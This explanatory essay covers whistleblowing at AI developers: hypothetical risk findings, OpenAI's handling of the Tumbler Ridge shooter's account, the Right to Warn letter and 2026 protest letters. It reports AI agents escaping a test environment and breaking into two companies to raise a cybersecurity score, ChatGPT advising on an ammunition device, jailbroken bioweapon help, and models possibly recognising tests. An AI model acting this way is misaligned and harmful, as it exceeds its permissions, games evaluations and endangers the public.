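# Reporting Safety Concerns at AI Developers When No Rule Has Been Broken

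## Reporting a broken rule and reporting a danger

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their new artificial intelligence (AI) models before releasing them. Some of these tests check whether a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. The employees who run the tests see evidence that outsiders do not have, and some come to believe their employer is about to do something unsafe. Where they can report this concern depends on company policies and on whistleblower laws, which forbid employers to punish staff for certain disclosures. Most of these policies and laws are designed for cases in which somebody has broken a rule.

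A violation report is a report that someone has broken a law, a regulation or a company policy. A risk judgment is an employee's belief that conduct is dangerous, whether or not it breaks any rule. The same facts can lead to both. For example, a company might skip a test that its own policy requires, and an employee might also think the untested model is dangerous. The hard cases are those in which an employee thinks conduct is dangerous but no rule has been broken.

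The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes one such case. A company's internal tests show that a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make biological weapons. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to warn the government. California's general whistleblower statute, which covers reports of legal violations, would protect that employee only if the release broke a law.

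### An example with two findings

In a hypothetical case, a tester works for an AI developer in California that is about to release a new model. The developer has published a safety framework, its rules for testing models and limiting severe risks. Staff have run every test the framework requires, and the executives with authority over releases have properly approved this one. But the tester has reached two conclusions about what the model will do once it is public.

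| | What the model may help someone do | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A | Carry out a biological attack | 1 in 200 | 200 | 1/200 × 200 = 1 |
| Finding B | Carry out a bombing | 1 in 20 | 20 | 1/20 × 20 = 1 |

The figures are hypothetical. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill, so each finding carries one expected death. This is an average over many imagined releases. In 199 out of 200 releases, finding A would lead to no attack. Neither finding involves a violation of law or company policy.

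Finding B resembles a second case that the Institute for Law & AI describes, in which a model gives effective guidance on conventional explosives. It belongs beside finding A because the texts that govern what an employee may report seldom refer to expected harm. Their criteria tend to be the size of the possible disaster or the type of weapon. California's SB 53, for instance, requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of very large property damage. Two dangers with the same expected harm can therefore receive quite different treatment.

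### What an investigator can and cannot settle

Suppose first that the developer's policy had required two independent teams to attack the model's safeguards and that the company had hired only one. An investigator can compare the policy with the records. People may disagree about what "independent" means, but they are all interpreting the same text.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, allows staff to report potential noncompliance with the policy, under their names or anonymously. The company commits to investigating promptly, taking corrective action if it substantiates the report, and recording its findings. Substantiating a report means showing that somebody departed from the policy.

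A procedure of this type handles Finding A badly. The investigator checks that the tests took place and that the right people signed, finds everything in order, and closes the file. This is the correct result under the procedure, but nobody has considered whether the tester's estimate of 1 in 200 is about right or whether the company should accept that risk.

An investigator who did want to consider it would find the number hard to check, because there is no long record of similar releases from which to count attacks. The tester has to estimate it from test results, expert opinion and a guess about how many people would attempt an attack. With the same evidence, one colleague might say 1 in 2,000 and another 1 in 20, which would put the expected deaths at 0.1 or 10. A year without an attack would not show who was right, since all three would have predicted it. The Institute for Law & AI's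 *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* makes a related point. Because AI risks are novel and probabilistic, it is extremely difficult to work out the exact harm that could follow, and employees who must clear a numerical threshold may stay silent.

People who agree on the number could still disagree about the release. A manager might accept 1 in 200 but reply that the release adds little risk because a competitor's model already offers the same help. Anthropic's policy calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis" and requires the board's explicit approval when such analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The manager might also say that the model's benefits outweigh the danger. The policy warns that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

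Correcting a breach enforces a decision the company has already made, whereas acting on finding A reverses one. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The same officer receives reports of noncompliance. To guard against this conflict of interest, the policy gives staff at least one other executive to report to, and also sends any report about the officer's own conduct to a board member. These are sensible precautions against misconduct, but they do less for an employee who thinks the officer followed the procedure honestly and got the answer wrong.

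The two kinds of report can overlap. Many rules contain words such as "reasonable" and "material", which an investigator cannot apply without some judgment about danger. A report about a danger can also become a report of a violation if the company makes false public statements about the risk. In the tester's case, however, the company has not lied or skipped any steps.

### How a developer can comply and still be thought dangerous

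Compliance would reassure the tester more if the rules came from somebody else. Safety frameworks are documents that developers write for themselves, and Anthropic describes its own as voluntary. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of model capability and the protections each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company committed itself to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance.)

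By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in early December it still listed the ninth as current. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Some changes affect what counts as a breach. In May 2025 the company narrowed one of its security standards to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the dangers in question did not warrant that protection. An employee who found a weakness of that kind in April could have argued that the company was failing its own standard, but by June the policy allowed the weakness and the employee could argue only that it was too risky.

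In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic went further and separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay its most capable models in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. An employee who thinks the company should hold back whatever its competitors do is disagreeing with the policy and has no breach of it to report.

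Outside review closes only part of the gap. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check that it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In a second kind of review, which does cover substance, outside experts read the company's Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of how dangerous its models are, and publish their disagreements. Anthropic says it is working towards making this a regular practice. For now, it commits to a full review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version of that report leaves out important information.

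A framework also covers only certain subjects, and a danger may fall outside them. Anthropic's concentrates on the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work, and automated research. The company handles other harms through separate documents, including its rules for users. If the tester's employer has a similar framework, the approving executives at least had to think about the subject of finding A, but finding B could have gone unexamined without anyone neglecting a duty under the framework.

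Safety tests can also miss dangers. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because such tests "may miss emerging risks" (it added that they may also be too cautious). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company thinks. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, the result is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A good result therefore shows that the testers did not find a dangerous ability, not that the model lacks it. An employee who suspects that the testing was too short or too easy may be right even if the model passed every required test.

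The law does little to supply the missing standard. The main federal response in the United States is a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to companies to police themselves. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Stricter federal rules have only been proposed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out principles for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing. State and European laws go further than federal law, but GovAI notes that they were built on the companies' own frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks California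 law if it departs from the framework it wrote and published, and employees can report that as a violation.

A law that imposed a duty of care could move the boundary between reporting a danger and reporting a violation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would place such a duty on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Under that duty, the tester could argue that releasing the model despite finding A was unlawful, and the risk judgment would also become a violation report. People could still dispute the 1 in 200, but a court or regulator would have to hear the dispute.

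Developers can be more careful than their rules demand. In April 2026, Anthropic added to its policy that it may consider a pause even where its specific commitments do not call for one. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that at the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. An employee who reports what they judge to be a danger, when no rule has been broken, is asking for this kind of decision, which the company is free to refuse.

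### Who might receive the concern

The tester's own manager can often act soonest, but may have worked on the release or argued for it. A compliance team knows how to investigate misconduct, but it may answer to people with a stake in the outcome. Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI's channels ran through the legal team that would also have to defend the company. The board can overrule the chief executive, but usually depends on executives for its information. A government body is outside the company and may have powers to investigate, but it may have no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. An outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety work, is more likely to understand the technical evidence and sometimes has staff working inside the company. The public, usually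 reached through the press, can put pressure on all the others, and in the experience of Transformer's reporter, whistleblowers go public only as a last resort.

### Employment at will

The tester's job may be at risk whichever recipient they choose. Private employees in the United States generally work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time, for almost any reason or none, unless a statute, a court doctrine or a contract forbids it. Most of OpenAI's staff were employed at will when Transformer looked at its policy, and dismissal could also cost them lucrative future payouts.

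No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead passed separate laws for individual industries, such as railways and food. Some of these laws protect only reports of violations, while others also protect reports of dangerous conditions that break no rule. State statutes fill some of the gaps. Where no statute applies, courts in many states bar employers from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established "public policy", and this often protects warnings about public safety. The Institute for Law & AI cautions that employees can seldom predict whether this doctrine will apply, even with a lawyer's help, because so much depends on how a particular court reads the facts.

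Trade secret law also gives more protection to people who report violations than to those who report dangers. Test results may be trade secrets, and an employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can be sued or even prosecuted. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The tester suspects no violation, so cannot rely on the immunity. There are reasons for caution about widening it. A law that protected every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees, and public disclosure of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it.

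All of this gives the tester a reason to look for a broken rule, perhaps a late form or an overstated sentence in a public report, and to report the finding along with it. The tester would be better protected, but the investigator would then spend time on the form or the sentence, and could correct either without changing the release.

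## OpenAI's decision not to alert police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI staff reviewed the ChatGPT account of a 17-year-old in British Columbia, Canada, who had been describing gun violence to the chatbot. Some wanted to alert the police, but the company banned the account without doing so. On February 10, 2026, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself.

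This disagreement resembles the one in the earlier example, although the danger came from one user and the tester was worried about a new model. Employees had evidence that outsiders lacked, some of them thought people might die, and, as far as anyone has shown, the company had followed its own procedure.

### What the staff saw and what the company did

Van Rootselaar described gun violence scenarios over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and human reviewers took over. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the reviewers had to determine whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. The company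 concluded that she had broken the policies and banned the account that month.

About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell Canadian police. OpenAI's test for a referral was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to a spokesperson quoted by The Decoder. O'Leary wrote that, based on what the company could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar later opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public and then gave to the police.

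Accounts differ on who made the final decision. The Decoder attributes it to management, while Fortune (2026) describes a group of staff who debated the question and decided against a referral. Survivors and victims' families, who are suing OpenAI, say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

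Some of the plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). According to one complaint, the head of that team, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it. This claim is made "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes without direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision, and said the investigators report to Kwon himself. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

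### A disagreement about risk

The company had banned the user for breaking a rule. The employees who wanted a referral were not accusing a colleague of a breach. Whether to refer the user to police depended on the words "credible" and "imminent" in the referral test. "Credible" concerns how likely the user is to act, and "imminent" concerns how soon. Two reviewers could read the same messages, apply the test honestly and disagree.

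An employee could have argued that the company had misapplied its own threshold, which would have made the complaint look more like a violation report. But an investigator would first have had to decide how dangerous the user was to settle it.

The plaintiffs' account mostly concerns whether the threat was credible, and the evidence on whether it was imminent is less favourable to them. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a man with conspiring in the attack. They allege that he and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations from November 2025, and that in January 2026 she was still raising the question of whether to attack a mall or her old school. If the allegations are true, the attack may not have been imminent in any ordinary sense in June 2025. OpenAI could then have applied its threshold correctly and still not reported her, in which case the threshold deserves more criticism than the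 way OpenAI applied it.

### The routes open to the staff

The dissenting employees took the ordinary route of making a recommendation to the people with authority over the case. They could also have used OpenAI's general policy for raising concerns, which includes channels through the legal team. Kwon says that the legal department and the investigators both report to him. If this was also true in June 2025, a formal complaint could have ended up with the executive responsible for the original decision. News accounts of the case mention a debate and a recommendation, but no formal report.

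An employee could have called the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police, without permission. But that would have meant disclosing a user's private conversations against the company's decision, and OpenAI requires its reviewers to follow confidentiality and data protection rules. California's SB 53 had not yet taken effect, and it would have given the employee little help anyway because an attack of this size is below its casualty threshold.

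British Columbia's lawsuit cites OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The newspaper's first report came out after the shooting, too late for publicity to reverse the decision.

### Arguments over the threshold

A company that reports every violent conversation will mostly report harmless people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that users write about violence in fiction, ask about it in history and the news, or vent anger. O'Leary's letter stresses the privacy of the vast majority of the service's hundreds of millions of users. A visit from armed officers can also frighten or endanger someone in a mental health crisis, and people who expect their chats to reach the police may stop asking for help.

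The number of flagged accounts also matters. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 10 belong to people who will later attack someone. These figures, and the performance of the two rules below, are hypothetical.

| Referral rule | Attackers reported, out of 10 | Harmless users reported, out of 9,990 | Reports that concern an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 100 | 5 in 105, or 1 in 21 |
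| Loose | 8 | 1,000 | 8 in 1,008, or 1 in 126 |

Moving from the strict rule to the loose one means catching three more attackers and reporting 900 more harmless people, or 300 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that trade-off to prevent a school shooting, but they might hesitate if the police began to skim the reports because each one was only one-sixth as likely to be about an attacker.

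The first objection to OpenAI's threshold is that it requires danger to be "imminent". Someone who plans an attack for months will not meet that requirement for most of the time in which police could still intervene calmly. Users may also leave out the details that would show a plan. O'Leary's letter concedes that a person may be dangerous even without discussing "the target, means, and timing" with a chatbot.

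OpenAI also had only part of the evidence. Police had been to the Van Rootselaar home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized firearms there and later returned them. The reviewers in California presumably knew none of this, and the police did not know about the chats. A message that seems ambiguous on its own may seem alarming alongside such a record. This is a reason to refer cases the company finds doubtful, because the recipient can check them against information the company lacks.

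The ban also had drawbacks, because it punished the user without warning anybody near her and closed the account that OpenAI's staff knew to watch. The company has since described some options other than contacting the police. If it detects acute distress in a teenager, it may notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's, and in April it was preparing to let adults name a trusted contact.

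Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to who sets the threshold. He told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems. Whatever OpenAI's motives were in this case, a business suffers some of the harm from a false alarm, such as angry users and bad publicity, but most of the harm from a missed attack falls on strangers.

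### Judging the decision without hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias is a danger in judging any ignored warning. Also, the warnings that become famous are the ones that came true. If OpenAI's staff argued for referring other users to police and those users then did nothing violent, those arguments did not make the news.

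One terrible outcome cannot show whether the threshold was wrong. In the table, the strict rule misses five attackers, and even the loose rule misses two. Any rule short of reporting everyone will sometimes miss a killer, and after each miss someone will be able to point to the killer's messages. Judging a rule requires knowing how it performs across all the flagged accounts.

By the plaintiffs' account, though, the reviewers recommended alerting police eight months before the attack. If so, the criticism is more than hindsight. How much weight their recommendation deserves depends on their record. One shooting among 20 cases they wanted referred would mean they were very good at spotting danger, while one among 5,000 would make the warning much less informative. The descriptions of what they said also come from people speaking after the deaths, some of them parties to a lawsuit, and people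 may remember a warning as clearer than it was once it has come true.

On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of the chat logs on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The parties must still discuss whether to seal those. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) also recounts an earlier Mother Jones report that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. These messages count against OpenAI's June 2025 decision only if the reviewers had them at the time. Readers of the logs will therefore need to separate the shooter's first ChatGPT account from her second, which OpenAI says it had not found. A fairer test of the decision would mix the June messages with those of other flagged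 users and ask experts who did not know the outcomes which ones they would refer.

### New criteria, government demands and lawsuits

Solomon and other federal ministers met OpenAI in Ottawa on February 24, 2026. Solomon complained afterwards that the company had offered no "substantial new safety measures" (CFJC Today, *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*, 2026). Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly (BetaKit, *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*).

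Two days later, O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user need not spell out a target, a method and a time, and that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Under the new protocol, O'Leary wrote, the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The company had changed the evidence it would accept, but the basic standard stayed much the same. In April, OpenAI still described it as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

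O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", so that work began before the shooting. But the letter does not mention re-examining accounts the company had banned under the older approach. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess, for possible referral to the RCMP, every message it had flagged in the past year, as Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

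Canadian law had a gap in this area. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argued that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, had urged ministers in February to bring chatbots under a planned online harms law.

In the spring, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted police. Seven families sued in April, and 30 more plaintiffs followed on September 2. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued on September 21, seeking damages and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

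By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. On November 18 it asked the judge to dismiss them all, arguing that it had no duty to warn police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some users. OpenAI answers that neither it nor its chatbot is a licensed therapist.

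If the court accepts a duty to warn, a reviewer who thinks the company is wrongly keeping quiet about a dangerous user could report a suspected violation of law. Employees who make such reports usually have stronger legal protection.

### Whether a formal channel would have helped

In every account, someone at OpenAI considered calling the police and decided not to. The case shows that a concern can reach people who are able to act on it and still fail. A hotline that only delivered the same concern again would probably have led to the same decision. However, one case cannot show how often formal reports change decisions.

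A formal report could have prevented the shooting only if its recipient had been willing to reopen the question and had then disagreed with the first decision. The RCMP would also have had to act on the referral, and its action would have had to stop an attack that was still months away. Police contact and the seizure of guns had not been enough before. If each of these four steps had an even chance of success, given success at the one before, the chance of preventing the attack would be 1 in 16. These odds are invented, but the attack killed eight people, so even a 1 in 16 chance of preventing it would have saved half a life in expectation, in return for some paperwork and a second review.

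The design of the channel would have affected those odds. A recipient outside Kwon's chain of command might have been more willing to disagree. A written report would also have left an open file on this user, which someone could have reopened when OpenAI began to loosen its criteria.

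## The Right to Warn letter and later public warnings

In June 2024, a year before OpenAI staff debated the Tumbler Ridge account, 13 current and former employees of AI developers signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) to ask for ways to take a concern past their own managers. They called on companies to protect staff who raise "risk-related concerns", which need not involve a broken rule. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

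### What the letter asks for

Developers know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. The signatories argue that companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Employees could supply it, but broad confidentiality agreements let them speak only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". The signatories consider whistleblower law insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they fear "are not yet regulated".

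Congress had passed no law protecting such warnings about AI, so the tester in the earlier example would have been in the position the signatories describe.

The letter asks each company to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not use agreements to forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with "any vested economic benefit".
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise these concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
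3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise these concerns with the public if they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

The signatories accept that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. Until then, the signatories want employees to remain free to go to the public.

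These are promises for companies to make, and they mostly concern who may speak and to whom. None of them would require a board or a regulator to investigate a concern, respond to it, or delay a release while considering it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The demand about criticism came out of a dispute at OpenAI. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company's exit agreement barred former staff from criticising it for the rest of their lives. According to the Vox passages in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

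Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division who helped organise the letter, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left the company. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, and he estimated that the equity he was giving up was worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when it relies only on public facts, so refusing to sign left him free to say that OpenAI was reckless. But he was still bound by the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined, so he could not freely share inside information to support his criticism.

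Sam Altman apologised for the equity provision, saying that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* describes leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit paperwork. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that the company was removing the non-disparagement clause from that paperwork and releasing former staff from it, unless the promise had been mutual.

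By OpenAI's account, Kokotajlo did not lose his equity. But William Saunders, one of the letter's signatories, noted in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that OpenAI had still not clarified whether it might stop critics from ever selling theirs. OpenAI was private, so its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange, and a permanent bar on selling would have hurt them almost as much as losing the equity.

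OpenAI had therefore met much of the letter's demand about criticism 12 days before the letter appeared. But it had not released anyone from confidentiality, which the other three principles address.

### Who decides what counts

The letter mentions risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction, but it does not define a risk-related concern. Saunders defines one as an argument that a system "is causing now or could cause harm in the future". This definition has no minimum number of deaths and no list of weapons, so both of the tester's findings would qualify. A complaint that a chatbot gives poor tax advice would also qualify. Saunders excludes some things, such as public complaints about a manager that are unrelated to the company's systems.

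The letter also leaves open who applies the definition. If the company does, the executives who rejected a concern could also rule that it falls outside the policy. If the employee's own opinion is enough, almost any disclosure could qualify for protection. Many whistleblower laws take a middle course by requiring "reasonable cause to believe", which depends on whether the facts known to the employee could support the belief, not on whether it proves true. Someone applying that standard to finding A would only have to decide whether the test results could lead a sensible person to a figure like 1 in 200, not whether the figure was correct. Adding this requirement to the definition would exclude baseless claims.

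It is also unclear when other processes "have failed". In an example from Saunders, a company promises to respond to concerns within 30 days, and an employee who hears nothing then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as possible. The failure is clear in that case, but the tester's employer might instead reply on the tenth day that it has considered the estimate and accepts the risk. Saunders writes that employees should never need the fallback if the other processes are "fair and responsive", which suggests that a considered refusal should end the matter. However, he also says that companies should avoid retaliating against people who publicly claim the process has failed, and an employee who has lost the argument may well claim that. A company adopting the principles would have to say whether employees can still go public after a considered refusal.

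### Protecting confidential information

Saunders's explanation sorts information by how widely an employee may share it. Applied to the tester, it works roughly as follows.

| Information | Example | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and public facts | The tester thinks the release is reckless | Anyone |
| Confidential information that is not a trade secret | Managers' emails about whether 1 in 200 is acceptable | The board, regulators, the independent organisation and the public |
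| Trade secrets and other intellectual property | The method used to train the model | The board, regulators and the independent organisation; the public only if those routes fail or do not exist |

Companies can define "confidential" to include everything they have not published, so the line between the last two rows matters a great deal. Saunders limits trade secrets and intellectual property to information about how systems work that would help another organisation copy them. A test result showing that a model helps with biological weapons would not let a rival build the model, so by this definition the tester could publish it. A court might still treat the result as a trade secret, and the tester would then be relying on the company's promise not to retaliate.

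This classification does not address information that is dangerous in itself. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might be worthless to a competitor but very useful to an attacker. The letter's warning against releasing confidential information unnecessarily would discourage an employee from publishing the prompt, but an explicit exception for hazardous details would be safer.

Saunders wants concerns to go to every director, a regulator when relevant, and a technical expert at a body independent of the company. That body would have to keep the company's secrets and have no incentive to play down problems. Ideally, it would be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. Saunders contrasts this with a hotline to a single director who can identify the caller.

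Anonymity would be difficult to guarantee even with a better system. If four people ran the biological tests, the company could narrow down who wrote any report detailed enough to be useful. Taking a concern to the board under one's own name can also be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, says the company reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about poor cybersecurity and later dismissed him for supposedly leaking information. This is only his account, but it helps explain why the signatories asked for anonymity.

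### Replies to the letter

The group accused OpenAI of putting profits and growth first, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts, but offered little detail, which disappointed people looking for revelations. Sherwood News pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The complaint also resembled a report of a violation more than a warning about the unregulated dangers the letter described.

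Sherwood News acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. That is plausible, but people with nothing to disclose might write much the same letter. An independent organisation with access to the evidence could tell which explanation was right.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, objected that the letter concentrated on legal protection and neglected the ethical and social effects of AI. The group's lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, gave a reason for that emphasis in remarks quoted by TIME, calling employees "an important line of safety defense" that would disappear if they could not speak freely. Hammond's criticism applies to the letter as a warning, since readers learn little from it about any particular danger, but the letter's proposal for reporting channels did not depend on proving that one existed.

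### Resignations in 2026

Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent public departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, cited several "interconnected crises" in a two-page letter and described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, whose users had confided in it on an unprecedented scale.

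In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware, resigned from OpenAI over its agreement to supply AI to the US Defense Department. According to Michigan Public (2026), she objected that the company had announced the deal before adequately defining limits on certain uses. An internal channel for reporting violations is little use for a complaint like this, because the employee is objecting that the company has not yet written the rule.

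Employees who resign no longer have to fear dismissal, but they lose access to new test results and any vote or veto they had over a release. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right about the danger. Resignation letters also tend to be general, because confidentiality obligations usually continue after employees leave. Readers cannot check Sharma's description of pressure, for example, and it does not identify a decision that Anthropic could reverse.

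### "Pacing the Frontier"

Open letters spread the risk among many people. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. The largest letter of the year followed a security incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21. Its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

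A week later, 1,134 employees of AI developers published "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number of signatories later reached 1,324. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask any company to withdraw a model, and they did not allege that any rule had been broken.

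They were not defying their employers either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the senior signatories. OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a statement that Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Signing this letter was much less risky for an employee than signing the 2024 letter.

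The proposal does address the manager's reply to the tester that a competitor's model already offers the same help. The "prisoner's dilemma" in Axios's headline refers to this kind of problem, in which every company might prefer a joint slowdown but any company that slows down alone falls behind. The manager's reply would be much weaker if governments could check that all the developers had slowed down. But the tools for checking would take time to build, and the tester needs an answer before the release.

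### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, days after the company dismissed three safety researchers accused of mishandling sensitive information. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and, according to a Chinese account of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework.

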